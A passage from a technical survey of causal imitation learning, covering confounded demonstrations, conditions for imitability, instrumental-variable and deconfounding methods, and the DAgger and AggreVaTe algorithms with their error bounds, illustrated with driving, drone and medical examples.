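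Its other, more demanding premise is that the two models agree on every state that someone could set, including combinations that the environment never produces by itself. If the learner knows the expert's response only in some states, several models may agree on those and differ elsewhere, as the brake-indicator and warning-lamp models do. Sharing a graph also does not imply that two models agree. A policy that brakes exactly when the road is clear has the same graph as the driver but would be dangerous.

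### When the learner cannot see what the expert sees

Everything so far assumes that the learner's state includes whatever the expert responds to. If it doesn't, the learner may be unable to respond as the expert does, and the practical question becomes whether it can perform as well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* makes this question precise for a single decision. A reward $Y$, usually unrecorded, measures how well the decision turned out. The learner knows the causal graph, including where the hidden variables are, but not the functions that determine each variable's value. Its policy may depend only on certain recorded variables.

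The expert's performance is imitable if the learner can compute, from the distribution of the recorded variables, a policy $\pi$ such that

$$P(Y \mid do(\pi)) = P(Y)$$

in every causal model with that graph. Here $P(Y)$ is the distribution of the reward when the expert acts, and $do(\pi)$ replaces the expert's rule with $\pi$. The word "every" makes this a strict definition. To show that a graph is not imitable, it is enough to find one model in which no permitted policy matches the expert. It is also enough to find two models that produce the same recordings but have no matching policy in common.

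The motorway footage that does not show the tail light of the car in front provides an example. Let $W$ stand for the recorded positions and speeds, $B$ for the tail light, $A$ for the driver's action and $U$ for a random influence on the tail light. Each is either 0 or 1, and $W$ and $U$ are independent fair coin flips. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The paper's model, with the letters changed, is

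$$B = W \oplus U, \qquad A = W \oplus B \oplus 1, \qquad Y = A \oplus W \oplus B.$$

Substituting the second equation into the third gives $Y = 1$, so the expert always succeeds. The first equation implies that $W \oplus B = U$, so $Y = A \oplus U$. The expert sees both $W$ and $B$, can work out $U$ from them, and chooses the opposite value. The imitator sees only $W$, which carries no information about $U$, so it succeeds half the time whatever it does. Behavioural cloning correctly learns that the expert takes each action with probability 0.5 for either value of $W$, but a policy with those probabilities earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for the expert.

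Knowing all three equations would not help the imitator, because it would still lack the value of $U$ when it acts. Practice on the road wouldn't help either, unless someone added a sensor for the tail light.

Neither imitability nor identifiability of the reward implies the other, though the two are easy to confuse. The reward of a policy is identifiable if the learner can calculate $P(Y \mid do(\pi))$ from the recordings and the graph.

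Take first a case where the learner can match the expert without being able to calculate the reward. An action affects the outcome only through a recorded intermediate result $M$, and no hidden variable interferes. The learner copies the overall frequencies of the expert's actions, so that $\pi(a) = P(a)$, and then

$$P(Y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{a,m} P(Y \mid m)\,P(m \mid a)\,\pi(a) = P(Y).$$

The policy matches the expert whatever the reward is. But since nobody recorded $Y$, the learner cannot say how good either of them is.

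In the opposite case, a doctor sees a symptom that the records omit. The symptom has two equally common forms, 0 and 1, and the doctor always gives the drug with the same number. In 90% of patients, the drug produces a substance in the blood with the same number as the drug, and in the rest it produces the other substance. A patient recovers exactly when the substance matches the symptom. The records contain the drug $a$, the substance $m$ and, this time, the outcome $Y$. They show that 90% of patients recover.

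A result from causal inference called the front-door formula gives the recovery rate if everybody received drug $a$ regardless of symptoms:

$$P(Y{=}1 \mid do(a)) = \sum_{m} P(m \mid a) \sum_{a'} P(a')\,P(Y{=}1 \mid m, a').$$

Because the doctor's choice always matches the symptom, the recorded patients recovered exactly when $m = a'$. The inner sum is therefore the share of patients who received the drug with the same number as $m$. This share is 0.5 for either substance, so the whole expression is 0.5. Any policy that ignores the symptom will cure half the patients. The learner can calculate exactly how far it will fall short of the doctor, but no policy available to it would close the gap.

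*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* gives an abstract version of this example in which the expert always succeeds. This section adds the 10% of mismatches because the formula requires some recorded cases in which the drug and the substance differ.

These negative results apply to a graph as a whole, and imitation may still be possible given the probabilities in a particular dataset. For the same graph as in the medical example, the paper describes a model in which the expert responds to the hidden variable and gets the good outcome 82% of the time. An imitator that always takes action 0 does equally well, and one can calculate this from the recordings with the front-door formula. The paper calls such cases practically imitable. It also gives graphical conditions under which some policy matches the expert's performance whatever the probabilities are.

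### A hidden context that changes between recording and use

The imitator on the motorway never sees the tail light. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* studies a gap that looks less serious, because the learner sees the missing variable when it acts. This variable, called the context, stays fixed throughout each episode and might be a patient's disability or a user's interests. The expert knew the context, but the recordings omit it. (A learner that could not see the context when acting would have to infer it during the episode, which brings errors of its own.) The learner may also practise in the environment, but it receives no reward signal. It must work out how the expert responded to the context without having a record of it.

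A courier's deliveries can illustrate the paper's toy example. Each order names address B or address C, and the courier delivers to the address on the order. The recordings show the trips but not the orders, so they are consistent with both a policy of delivering to the address on the order and a policy of delivering to the other one.

- If half of all orders are for B, both policies send half the trips to each address, and the recordings cannot separate them.
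- If 70% of orders are for B, and the learner may assume that this was also true during the recordings, they can. The courier went to B on 70% of trips, and the reversed policy would have gone there on 30%.
- If the share of orders may have changed since the recordings, they cannot. The same trips fit a courier who reversed every order at a time when only 30% of orders were for B.

A learner that picks the reversed policy will get every delivery wrong. It can't detect the error because it has no access to the reward, and nothing in its data rules out that the customers want their parcels at the other address.

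The paper's general theorem applies when there are at least as many contexts as actions and the context does not affect how actions change the state. Under these conditions, there are two policies that produce the same recordings under suitable distributions of the context. Each is the best possible policy under one reward function and the worst possible under another. The paper concludes that the data are useless for imitation without further information about the contexts or the reward. This is a worst-case result, because the theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, but does not show that every set of recordings fits more than one policy.

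Quite weak information about the contexts can be enough. The reversed courier policy could be the true one only if the odds of an order for B were 3 to 7 during the recordings and are 7 to 3 now, a change by a factor of more than five. Anyone who can exclude so large a change can exclude that policy. The paper analyses limits of this kind. If the odds of each context change by at most a factor $\Gamma$, the frequency with which a given policy visits any state and takes any action there changes by at most $\Gamma - 1$. This bound narrows the candidate policies when $\Gamma$ is close to 1. Once $\Gamma$ reaches 2, the bound excludes nothing, because no two frequencies can differ by more than 1.

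The simulated recommender system shows the same danger in a larger problem. The context was 20 user features, and the system recommended lists of 10 documents. When the researchers shifted the distribution of users all the way to a mirror image of the one behind the demonstrations, imitation produced a catastrophic policy, although it was optimal by the imitator's own measure. The researchers chose these distributions to test severe shifts and say the distributions may not be realistic.

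The learner is better off if the context affects how the environment behaves but not the reward. A policy's return is then the sum of the rewards $r(s,a)$, weighted by how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, so any policy with the same frequencies as the expert earns the same return. The researchers tested this in a 15-by-15 grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a mine. The hidden context included the layout of the walls and the positions of the goal and the mine. The agent did about equally well whether or not the distribution of wall layouts had changed since the demonstrations, but the distribution of goal and mine positions stayed the same throughout.

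The corresponding theorem makes the stronger claim that every policy with the expert's frequencies is optimal in the new environment. This requires the further condition that the new mix of contexts allows no higher return than the old one. Suppose the road was closed on half of the recorded trips, and the expert turned back on those trips, but the road is now always open. Suppose also that the context includes the time of day, and that half the trips are by day and half by night. A policy that drives on by day and turns back by night has the same frequencies as the expert and the same success rate of 50%, although it could have arrived every time by always driving on.

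## Assumptions under which demonstrations alone are enough

A learner that can neither query the expert nor act in the environment has to make up for the missing evidence with assumptions. The most familiar assumption is that the learner sees everything the expert responds to, and *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* proves what follows from it. Suppose the learner's policy can use every parent of the action $A$ in the causal graph, and no hidden variable influences both $A$ and another variable. Then the policy

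$$\pi(a \mid \mathrm{pa}(A)) = P(a \mid \mathrm{pa}(A)),$$

where $\mathrm{pa}(A)$ stands for the values of the parents, matches the expert's performance whatever the reward is. It responds to its inputs with the same probabilities as the expert, so putting it in the expert's place leaves everything else in the model as it was.

This theorem gives behavioural cloning a causal justification. The learner doesn't have to know which recorded features are the parents, because once it has their values, other features that precede the action add no information about the action. The theorem doesn't justify a policy that uses features that follow the action. For example, if the camera takes each picture just after the pedal moves, the brake light in the picture is an effect of the action.

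The theorem's conditions fail if the driver responds to something missing from the recordings, such as the tail light of the car in front. They also fail if a hidden influence affects the recorded action, for example when wind pushes a drone off the course its pilot intended.

### Choosing inputs from a causal diagram

If the recordings omit one of the expert's inputs, a learner that knows the causal graph can sometimes still match the expert by choosing the right inputs for itself. A set $Z$ of recorded variables that precede the action $A$ satisfies the "$\pi$-backdoor" condition if $A$ and the reward $Y$ are independent given $Z$ once the arrows out of $A$ are deleted from the graph. Deleting those arrows removes the action's effect on the reward, so any remaining dependence comes from common causes. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* proves that the expert's performance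 is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and that $P(a \mid z)$ is then an imitating policy.

In the motorway example, the unrecorded tail light affects both the driver's action and the outcome, so no set of recorded variables satisfies the condition. If the tail light affected only the action, the recorded positions and speeds would be enough.

The condition can also rule out using an input that the learner observes. In an invented example, a driver brakes exactly when the tail light ahead is on. A car in the left lane brakes if the same tail light is on or if there is ice on the road. The driver skids if they brake on ice. The tail light is on half the time and, independently, there is ice half the time. The recordings show only when the two cars brake.

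The driver ignores the ice and skids a quarter of the time, as does an imitator that ignores the other car and brakes at random half the time. A second imitator uses the other car as an input and exactly matches the driver's probability of braking given what the other car does. It brakes two thirds of the time when the other car brakes, and never otherwise. Since the other car always brakes on ice, this imitator brakes on two thirds of the icy occasions and skids a third of the time. It predicts the driver better than the first imitator does, but it skids more often because its braking is correlated with the ice.

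The paper tested a similar graph in a simulation based on motorway recordings and measured the distance between the imitator's and the expert's reward distributions. The distance was 0.0018 when the policy ignored the neighbouring car's braking and 0.2937 when the policy used it.

Most tasks involve several decisions, and the right inputs for one may depend on how the learner makes the others. Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, extend the condition to such tasks. One of their graphs fits the following story. A radio announcement $R$ names the one bridge out of two that will be open today. The driver hears it and enters that bridge in the navigation system ($A_1$), and the display $D$ shows the route. At the fork, everybody can see which bridge has its gate open ($G$). The driver follows the display ($A_2$) and arrives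 if the gate is open ($Y$). The imitator has no radio. The arrows are

$$R \to A_1 \to D \to A_2 \to Y, \qquad R \to G \to Y.$$

An imitator that follows the display, as the driver does, arrives half the time, because it has to enter a bridge at random. An imitator that turns towards the open gate always arrives, although the driver never looked at the gate. Using both inputs would be unsafe, because they always agree in the recordings, so the imitator would have no example of what to do when they differ.

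The sequential condition finds the right input by working backwards.

1. Take the last action, $A_2$, and condition on $G$. The only path that links $A_2$ to $Y$ through a common cause runs through $G$, so the condition holds.
2. Redraw the graph with the imitator's rule in place, so that $G$ is the only parent of $A_2$. The first action now affects the display and nothing else, so it no longer matters which bridge the imitator enters.

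Conditioning on $D$ would also have passed the first step, but $A_1$ would then still affect the outcome, and the imitator has nothing to base $A_1$ on. In general, at each action either the backdoor condition must hold or the action must no longer affect the reward, given the imitator's rules for all later actions. Kumor and colleagues prove that this criterion is necessary and sufficient for imitability, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm for finding suitable inputs.

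They also drew 10,000 random models for each of four small graphs. In a graph where a later action has to make up for an earlier one, the average gap between the expert's and the imitator's mean reward was 0.04% with the right inputs, 0.26% with all available inputs and 0.27% with the recorded parents. The wrong inputs can ruin a policy, as at the bridges, but when the model is random they widen the gap only slightly on average.

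Both conditions require a causal diagram that includes the hidden variables, which Kumor and colleagues call a fundamental requirement. If the announcement also changes the traffic, and therefore the chance of arriving on time, the diagram needs an arrow from $R$ to $Y$. Turning towards the open gate then no longer guarantees matching the driver's performance. No one can tell from the demonstrations that the diagram lacks this arrow, because they record neither $R$ nor $Y$.

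For long tasks, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* replaces the calculation over the whole episode with one over a sliding window of recent steps. This is correct if influences reach back only a limited number of steps and the causal structure doesn't change over time. Cloning with inputs chosen from the diagram achieved 88.9% of the expert's success rate in a maze that took about 300 steps, 71.2% in one that took about 700, and 30.8% with a humanoid robot and more than 1,000 steps. The paper attributes the decline to covariate shift. Its own algorithms, Causal SQIL and Causal IQ-Learn, learn from practice in the environment as well as from demonstrations.

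### Earlier states as instruments

The graphical conditions have to work for every set of functions that could connect the variables, so a learner that can assume something about those functions may succeed where the conditions fail. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to noise that affects several recorded actions in a row, such as a persistent wind.

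A simple drone shows the problem. Let $s_t$ be its distance to the right of the line it should follow, and $a_t$ its recorded sideways movement. The pilot tries to correct a fraction $k$ of the distance at every step, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and each gust $u_t$ lasts for two steps:

$$a_t = -k s_t + u_t + u_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+1} = s_t + a_t.$$

The gust $u_{t-1}$ has already pushed the drone to the right by the time it reaches $s_t$, and it is still pushing. In the recordings, a drone on the right therefore seems to correct its course less than the pilot intends. If the gusts are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of $s_t$ settles at $2/k$ and its covariance with $u_{t-1}$ is 1. A regression of $a_t$ on $s_t$ then has the slope

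$$-k + \frac{1}{2/k} = -\frac{k}{2}.$$

However long the recording, the clone corrects half as strongly as the pilot.

Econometricians handle this kind of problem with an instrumental variable, or instrument. It must be independent of the confounder, be correlated with the input, and affect the outcome only through the input. The previous state $s_{t-1}$ qualifies, because the drone had reached it before the gust $u_{t-1}$ began. The learner looks for a policy whose errors are zero on average for every value of the instrument:

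$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(s_t) \mid s_{t-1}] = 0.$$

For the drone, this gives the slope $\operatorname{Cov}(a_t, s_{t-1}) / \operatorname{Cov}(s_t, s_{t-1}) = -k$, which is the pilot's own rule.

Swamy and colleagues propose two algorithms for the general case. ResiduIL trains the policy against an adversary trained to predict the policy's errors from the previous state, and it needs only recordings. DoubIL first clones the expert and uses the clone in a simulator to generate new versions of each next state. It then trains a second policy to predict the recorded actions from these states, which do not contain the recorded gusts. Both did better than plain cloning in simulations of a lunar lander and two running robots, and with enough data they nearly matched the expert on the robots. The experimenters added noise that lasted two steps, matching the model's assumption, so these results don't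 show how well the algorithms work in real wind.

Three of the assumptions could easily fail for a real pilot. If the pilot also reacts to where the drone was a moment ago, the previous state affects the action directly and is no longer an instrument. If the wind changes how well the controls work instead of adding to the movement, the data give only upper and lower bounds on the pilot's rule. If gusts last longer, the learner has to use an earlier state as the instrument, which is less closely related to the current one. If the wind never changed during the flight, no earlier state would be a valid instrument. Swamy and colleagues bound the loss in total reward by $c\kappa\epsilon T^2$, where $\epsilon$ measures how far the policy is from satisfying the equation above, $c$ depends on the noise, and $\kappa$ grows as the instrument weakens.

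The drone pilot knows nothing relevant that the recordings omit. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, allow for an expert who does. Their example is an airline whose staff set profit margins with knowledge of seasons and events that the data omit. Fluctuating operating costs, which the staff don't know at the time, then alter the final price. Writing $u_t^o$ for what only the expert sees and $u_t^{\varepsilon}$ for what neither sees, they assume

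$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t^o) + u_t^{\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The learner aims for the average of $\pi_E(s_t, u_t^o)$ given the history of states and actions. If the noise at one step is independent of the noise $k$ steps earlier, the history up to that earlier step can serve as the instrument. The algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to predict the current history and action from the history $k$ steps before. It then fits the policy to samples from these predictions. In a ticket-pricing simulation and several simulated robot tasks, DML-IL outperformed existing causal methods. Methods that did not separate the two kinds of confounder failed to imitate the pricing expert correctly.

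The user must supply $k$ or an upper bound on it. Shao's thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, acknowledges that real data may not meet the strong assumptions behind instrumental variables. Even with an instrument, the expert's earlier actions in the recorded history are evidence about what the expert knew, but when the learner acts, the history contains its own actions instead, which provide no such evidence.

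### A hidden variable that stays fixed

*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) addresses this last problem for a hidden variable $\theta$ that stays fixed throughout an episode. In one example, a slot machine has five arms. One special arm pays out with probability 3/4 and each of the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which arm is special, and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

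Suppose a cloned policy with access to the history pulls an arm at random and wins nothing. Based on the failure alone, that arm is a third as likely to be the special one as each other arm. But in the demonstrations, the expert pulls the special arm six times as often as each other arm. A policy that treats its own pull as the expert's multiplies the odds by six, so it assigns the arm it chose twice the probability of being special that it assigns each other arm. The policy therefore tends to repeat its first choice, which is another case of latching.

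The remedy is to infer $\theta$ only from how the environment responds and to treat past actions as interventions. Vuorio and colleagues show that demonstrations alone can determine the resulting "interventional policy". Their argument has three steps.

1. Since $\theta$ is fixed, each demonstration $i$ comes from one environment and one version of the expert's policy.
2. Suppose every combination of state and action occurs infinitely often in each demonstration, a condition known as recurrence. Counting then gives the exact transition probabilities $\hat p_i(s' \mid s, a)$ and the exact expert policy $\hat\pi_i(a \mid s)$ for that demonstration.
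3. When the learner acts, it weights each demonstration by how well its transition probabilities explain what has happened so far, and averages the expert policies with these weights:

$$\hat\pi(a_t \mid s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_t) = \sum_i w_i\,\hat\pi_i(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w_i \propto \prod_{j<t} \hat p_i(s_{j+1} \mid s_j, a_j).$$

The weights don't include the expert's action probabilities, so the learner's own choices no longer count as evidence about $\theta$. With infinitely many demonstrations of infinite length, the result is exactly the interventional policy.

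Recurrence is a strict requirement. It rules out any expert who always takes the same action in a given state and any task that ends when the goal is reached. A fixed $\theta$ may also be unrealistic. Vuorio and colleagues give the example of a car that drives through several stretches of road with different conditions. The interventional policy may also perform badly. If $\theta$ determines what the expert wants but doesn't affect how the environment responds, as with the courier's orders, the weights never change, so the learner keeps choosing according to the average of the experts.

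Their practical algorithm drops recurrence, but it needs interaction with the environment as well as recordings. The learner runs its own policy and uses the resulting data to train a network that infers $\theta$ from transitions. It then applies this network to the stored demonstrations and clones the expert's actions given the inferred $\theta$. It needs neither expert queries nor rewards. In three simulated control tasks, the algorithm clearly beat plain cloning. It matched DAgger, a method that queries the expert during training, in two of the tasks and came close in the third. The experimenters generated new demonstrations without limit, so the results give little indication of how many a real application would need. The paper also describes a variant without new interaction, but its learning problem is harder in practice.

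### Heuristics as hidden assumptions

Engineers often use simpler remedies that come without a causal model, but each of them works only if something is true of the expert.

The simplest way to stop a policy from copying its earlier actions is to remove past observations from its input. This assumes that the current observation contains everything the expert responds to. A driver who saw a cyclist disappear behind a van will slow down, but a policy that receives only the current image has no information about the cyclist. Removing past observations also leaves traces of past actions in the current image, such as the brake light.

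Dropout on the inputs hides randomly chosen features during training, whether they are causes or nuisance variables, so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. In the earlier example, one learner's network is too weak to recognise pedestrians reliably. Its policy has to use the pedestrian detector while the light is hidden, but it can go back to using the light when driving the car, because the light is always visible there.

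*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* keeps the history but removes information about the previous action from the features the policy extracts from it. It does this adversarially, training one network to recover the previous action from those features and the policy to prevent this. In the brake-light example, the current action equals the previous one in 998 frames out of 1,000, so removing all information about the previous action would leave the policy with almost none about the right action. The penalty therefore has to target only information about the previous action beyond what the current action implies. The method assumes that this extra information is a nuisance. If the expert really does act out of habit, the previous action is a cause of the current one, and the penalty would remove information the policy needs.

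On six standard control tasks, the method greatly reduced copying and outperformed some methods that had access to the environment. The improvement was not significant when the inputs were images, and the paper leaves causal confusion in image-based control as an open question.

### Recordings of experiments

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) considers an expert that, unlike those discussed so far, experiments before performing the task. The expert faces a system of five variables whose causal graph changes from episode to episode. It sets each variable in turn, observes the effect on the others, and then uses what it found to maximise a designated goal variable. The learner is trained by behavioural cloning on these episodes and never acts during training.

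The researchers withheld some causal links from training. Variable D never influenced E in training, even indirectly, although a common cause could make them correlated, but in testing D had the strongest influence on E. The cloned agent carried out the experiments, found the new link and earned close to the optimal reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy better than simpler rules, such as relying on correlations or repeating the action that had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five relevant ones, and the agent learned to experiment on only those, even when that combination of five had never occurred in training.

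Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. When given a few examples of experiments with explanations and reasoning, the model could apply the strategy to new cases. In a more complex simulated environment, explanations let agents generalise correctly even from training data in which the possible causes were perfectly confounded.

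These results refute the claim that a system trained only on passive data can never do more than exploit correlations, but not the argument that passive data can leave the causes of an expert's actions undetermined. The expert in the five-variable task relies on the goal and the results of its experiments, and the learner observes both, so the conditions for valid cloning hold. The recordings also contain interventions, although the learner did not choose them. In a follow-up test, observing the new system was not enough, so the agent still has to intervene when deployed.

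The brake-light recordings contain no comparable experiment for a learner to copy, because a motorist on an ordinary journey never covers the dashboard light to find out whether they would still brake.

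## Asking the expert about states the learner reached

If the expert is still available after the demonstrations, the learner can ask for evidence that the recordings lack. In interactive imitation learning, the learner acts for a while and the expert then says what they would have done in the states it reached. The standard algorithm is DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed for games and handwriting recognition in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2011). *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies it to agents built on language models, with a teacher model as the expert.

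### The DAgger algorithm

DAgger trains a sequence of policies $\hat\pi_1, \hat\pi_2, \ldots$ on a dataset that grows from round to round. Round $i$ has four steps.

1. Run some episodes with a mixture of the expert $\pi^*$ and the current policy $\hat\pi_i$. At each step, the expert chooses the action with probability $\beta_i$, and otherwise the policy does.
2. Ask the expert which action they would take in each state visited.
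3. Add these pairs of state and action to the pairs from all earlier rounds.
4. Train the next policy $\hat\pi_{i+1}$ on the whole dataset by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the algorithm returns the policy that performs best in validation.

Usually $\beta_1 = 1$, so the first round is behavioural cloning. In the simplest version, the learner makes every decision in later rounds, and the expert's answers don't affect the episode in progress. If the learner steers towards the verge and the expert's answer is "left", the car still goes towards the verge, and the next question is about a state closer to it. The dataset therefore includes the states that follow a mistake, along with the right response to each.

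Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart can fall off the track. A person supplied the correct steering for each image. Adding more of the expert's laps did not improve cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a policy that kept the kart from ever falling off.

In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings didn't show what to do right next to one. DAgger's early policies also got stuck, but the expert labeled those positions, and later policies learned to get free. Letting the expert act half as often each round raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long, possibly because the early data contained fewer repeats of the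 same stuck position.

DAgger also collects more labels than a single round of cloning, which could explain some of its advantage. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods with equal numbers of labels. Their simulated robot arm pushes objects aside to free a target, while the arm blocks part of the camera's view. The expert is a program that knows where every object is. With 26,373 labels, the learner succeeded in 66.7% of test scenes when the labels were on states that the expert reached, and in 87.8% when they were on states that the learner reached. With 111,555 labels, the rates were 78.8% and 90.7%, so cloning with the larger set still did worse than DAgger with the smaller one. The learner's input included its previous action, but the researchers didn't measure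 how much the policy relied on it, so the gain is not direct evidence about causal confusion.

### A quadratic and a linear error bound

The theory behind DAgger depends on whose states we use to measure the learner's error. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the learner's action differs from the expert's, averaged over the $T$ steps of an episode.

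If $\epsilon$ is the error on the expert's states, as in behavioural cloning, then

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives this result. Roughly, if the expert follows a fixed rule, the learner only visits states the expert would also have reached until it first disagrees with the expert. The probability that the first disagreement comes at step $t$ is therefore at most the learner's error rate at that step on the expert's states, and these rates add up to $T\epsilon$. After a disagreement, the learner may be in states that the expert never visits, where its error rate could be anything, so it could incur the full cost of 1 at each of up to $T$ steps. Multiplying $T\epsilon$ by $T$ gives the bound.

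The quadratic growth can happen. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a learner predicts each symbol in a sequence from the one before. In training, the previous symbol is always correct. In use, it is the learner's own output, so a mistake leads to further mistakes. With an error rate of 1% in training and a sequence of 100 symbols, the formula gives about 29 expected mistakes instead of 1.

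The linear bound uses the error on the states that the learner itself reaches. It also needs a measure of how much damage one wrong action can do. Let $Q^*_t(s,a)$ be the expected cost from step $t$ to the end if the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert acts from then on. The recoverability bound $u$ is a number such that

$$Q^*_t(s,a) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s)) \le u$$

for every action and every state that the learner can reach. Then

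$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon.$$

To prove this, let $\pi_{1:t}$ be a policy that follows the learner for $t$ steps and then hands over to the expert. With $t = 0$ it is the expert's policy, and with $t = T$ it is the learner's. Moving the handover back by one step changes only who acts at step $t$, so

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\big] = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^t_\pi}\big[Q^*_t(s,\pi(s)) - Q^*_t(s,\pi^*(s))\big],$$

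where $d^t_\pi$ is the distribution of the learner's state at step $t$. Each term is at most $u$ times the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and these probabilities add up to $T\epsilon$.

With $T = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the quadratic bound on the extra cost is 100, which is the most an episode can cost, so the bound rules nothing out. The linear bound is $u$. If the expert can always recover fast enough that a wrong action affects only five steps, $u$ is at most 5. But if a wrong action can send the car off a cliff, $u$ may be close to 100, and the linear bound is hardly better than the quadratic one.

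The two error rates differ greatly in the 100 steps of driving with one hazard. The rule "brake if the light is on" has an error of 0.02 on the driver's states. When the rule controls the car, it disagrees with the driver in all 50 steps of the hazard, so its error on its own states is 0.5. If the cost of an episode is the number of disagreements, then $u = 1$. The linear bound is 50, which equals the actual cost, while the quadratic bound is 200.

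Spencer and colleagues restate the quadratic bound with the error measured on the learner's own states. Their version is true because $u$ can't exceed $T$, but it no longer describes behavioural cloning, which controls only the error on the expert's states.

### What "no regret" guarantees

The linear bound applies to any policy that makes few errors on the states it reaches, but it doesn't provide a way to find such a policy. Training changes the policy, which changes the states where it must be accurate. Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating DAgger as online learning, in which a learner repeatedly commits to a choice before finding out how that choice will be scored.

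Leave aside the expert's share of the driving for now. In round $i$, the learner commits to the policy $\hat\pi_i$, and running it reveals the loss function

$$\ell_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_{\hat\pi_i}}[\ell(s,\pi)],$$

which measures how badly any policy $\pi$ would match the expert on the states that $\hat\pi_i$ reached. The average regret after $N$ rounds compares the learner's choices with the best single policy in hindsight:

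$$\gamma_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\hat\pi_i) - \epsilon_N, \qquad \epsilon_N = \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi).$$

An algorithm has no regret if $\gamma_N$ goes to zero or below as $N$ grows, no matter how the loss functions change from round to round. DAgger picks the policy with the lowest loss on all the data so far, which is called "follow the leader". This strategy has no regret if the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped as a function of the policy's parameters.

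The term $\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)$ is the loss of $\hat\pi_i$ on the states it reaches itself, as the linear bound requires. The best policy in the sequence has a loss no greater than the average, so its loss is at most $\epsilon_N + \gamma_N$. If this loss is an upper bound on the probability of disagreeing with the expert, the policy's extra cost is at most $uT(\epsilon_N + \gamma_N)$. Letting the expert choose some of the actions adds another term, because it changes which states the learner reaches, but this term goes to zero if the average of the $\beta_i$ does.

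"No regret" means only that the learner eventually does about as well as the best single policy in its class would have done on the collected states. If no policy in the class does well there, $\epsilon_N$ stays large. Gao and colleagues similarly note that the bounds depend on the loss achievable at the visited states and don't guarantee good performance from finite data. Cheng, Yan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Accelerating Imitation Learning with Predictive Models* that the bounds don't necessarily apply to the last policy either. And the loss of a deep network is generally not convex in its weights, so for most modern policies the theorem supports using the method but doesn't guarantee its performance.

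Cheng and colleagues also argue that the analysis is too pessimistic, because the expert and the environment stay the same from round to round. Their algorithms use a model to predict the next round's gradient. Under suitable assumptions, the part of the error that depends on the number of rounds $N$ shrinks as $1/N^2$, compared with $\ln N/N$ for DAgger.

### AggreVaTe: asking what an action costs

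DAgger treats all disagreements with the expert alike. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) illustrates this with a road along the edge of a cliff. A policy that immediately drives off the cliff and then keeps the wheel straight does well by DAgger's standard, because an expert in the falling car would also keep the wheel straight. Over 100 steps, this policy disagrees with the expert once, as often as a policy that makes one unnecessary lane change.

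The algorithm AggreVaTe ("aggregate values to imitate") uses the expert to estimate the cost of an action instead of to identify the right action. In each episode, the current policy chooses the actions until a randomly chosen step $t$. The learner then tries some action $a$ in the state $s$ it has reached, and the expert takes over until the episode ends. The total cost from step $t$ onwards is an estimate of $Q^*_t(s,a)$. The algorithm adds this estimate to the data from earlier rounds and trains the next policy to choose actions with a low predicted cost.

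Suppose the learner has to choose between two imperfect policies. One fails to brake in 1% of states, at an extra cost of 50 each time. The other brakes needlessly in 2% of states, at an extra cost of 1 each time. A learner that minimizes disagreements with the expert would choose the first policy, even though its average extra cost is 0.5 per step, compared with 0.02 for the second.

AggreVaTe's guarantee has the same form as DAgger's but without $u$, because AggreVaTe measures the cost of each disagreement as it arises, while DAgger's bound has to assume that every disagreement might be as costly as the worst one. In the limit of many rounds and unlimited data, AggreVaTe's extra cost is at most $T\epsilon_{\text{class}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{class}}$ is the average extra cost per decision of the best single policy in the class.

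These measurements are hard to collect. They require an observable cost and an expert who can take control, and a whole episode may yield only one estimate, whereas DAgger gets a label at every step. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first and then refining the result with AggreVaTe.

The estimates can also mislead a learner that is less skilled than the expert. Suppose the expert takes a short, narrow road between two cliffs, but the learner can only manage a longer, safer one. The estimated cost of turning onto the narrow road is low because the expert drives from there, so the learner may choose that road and eventually fall.

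### Why the labels work against causal confusion

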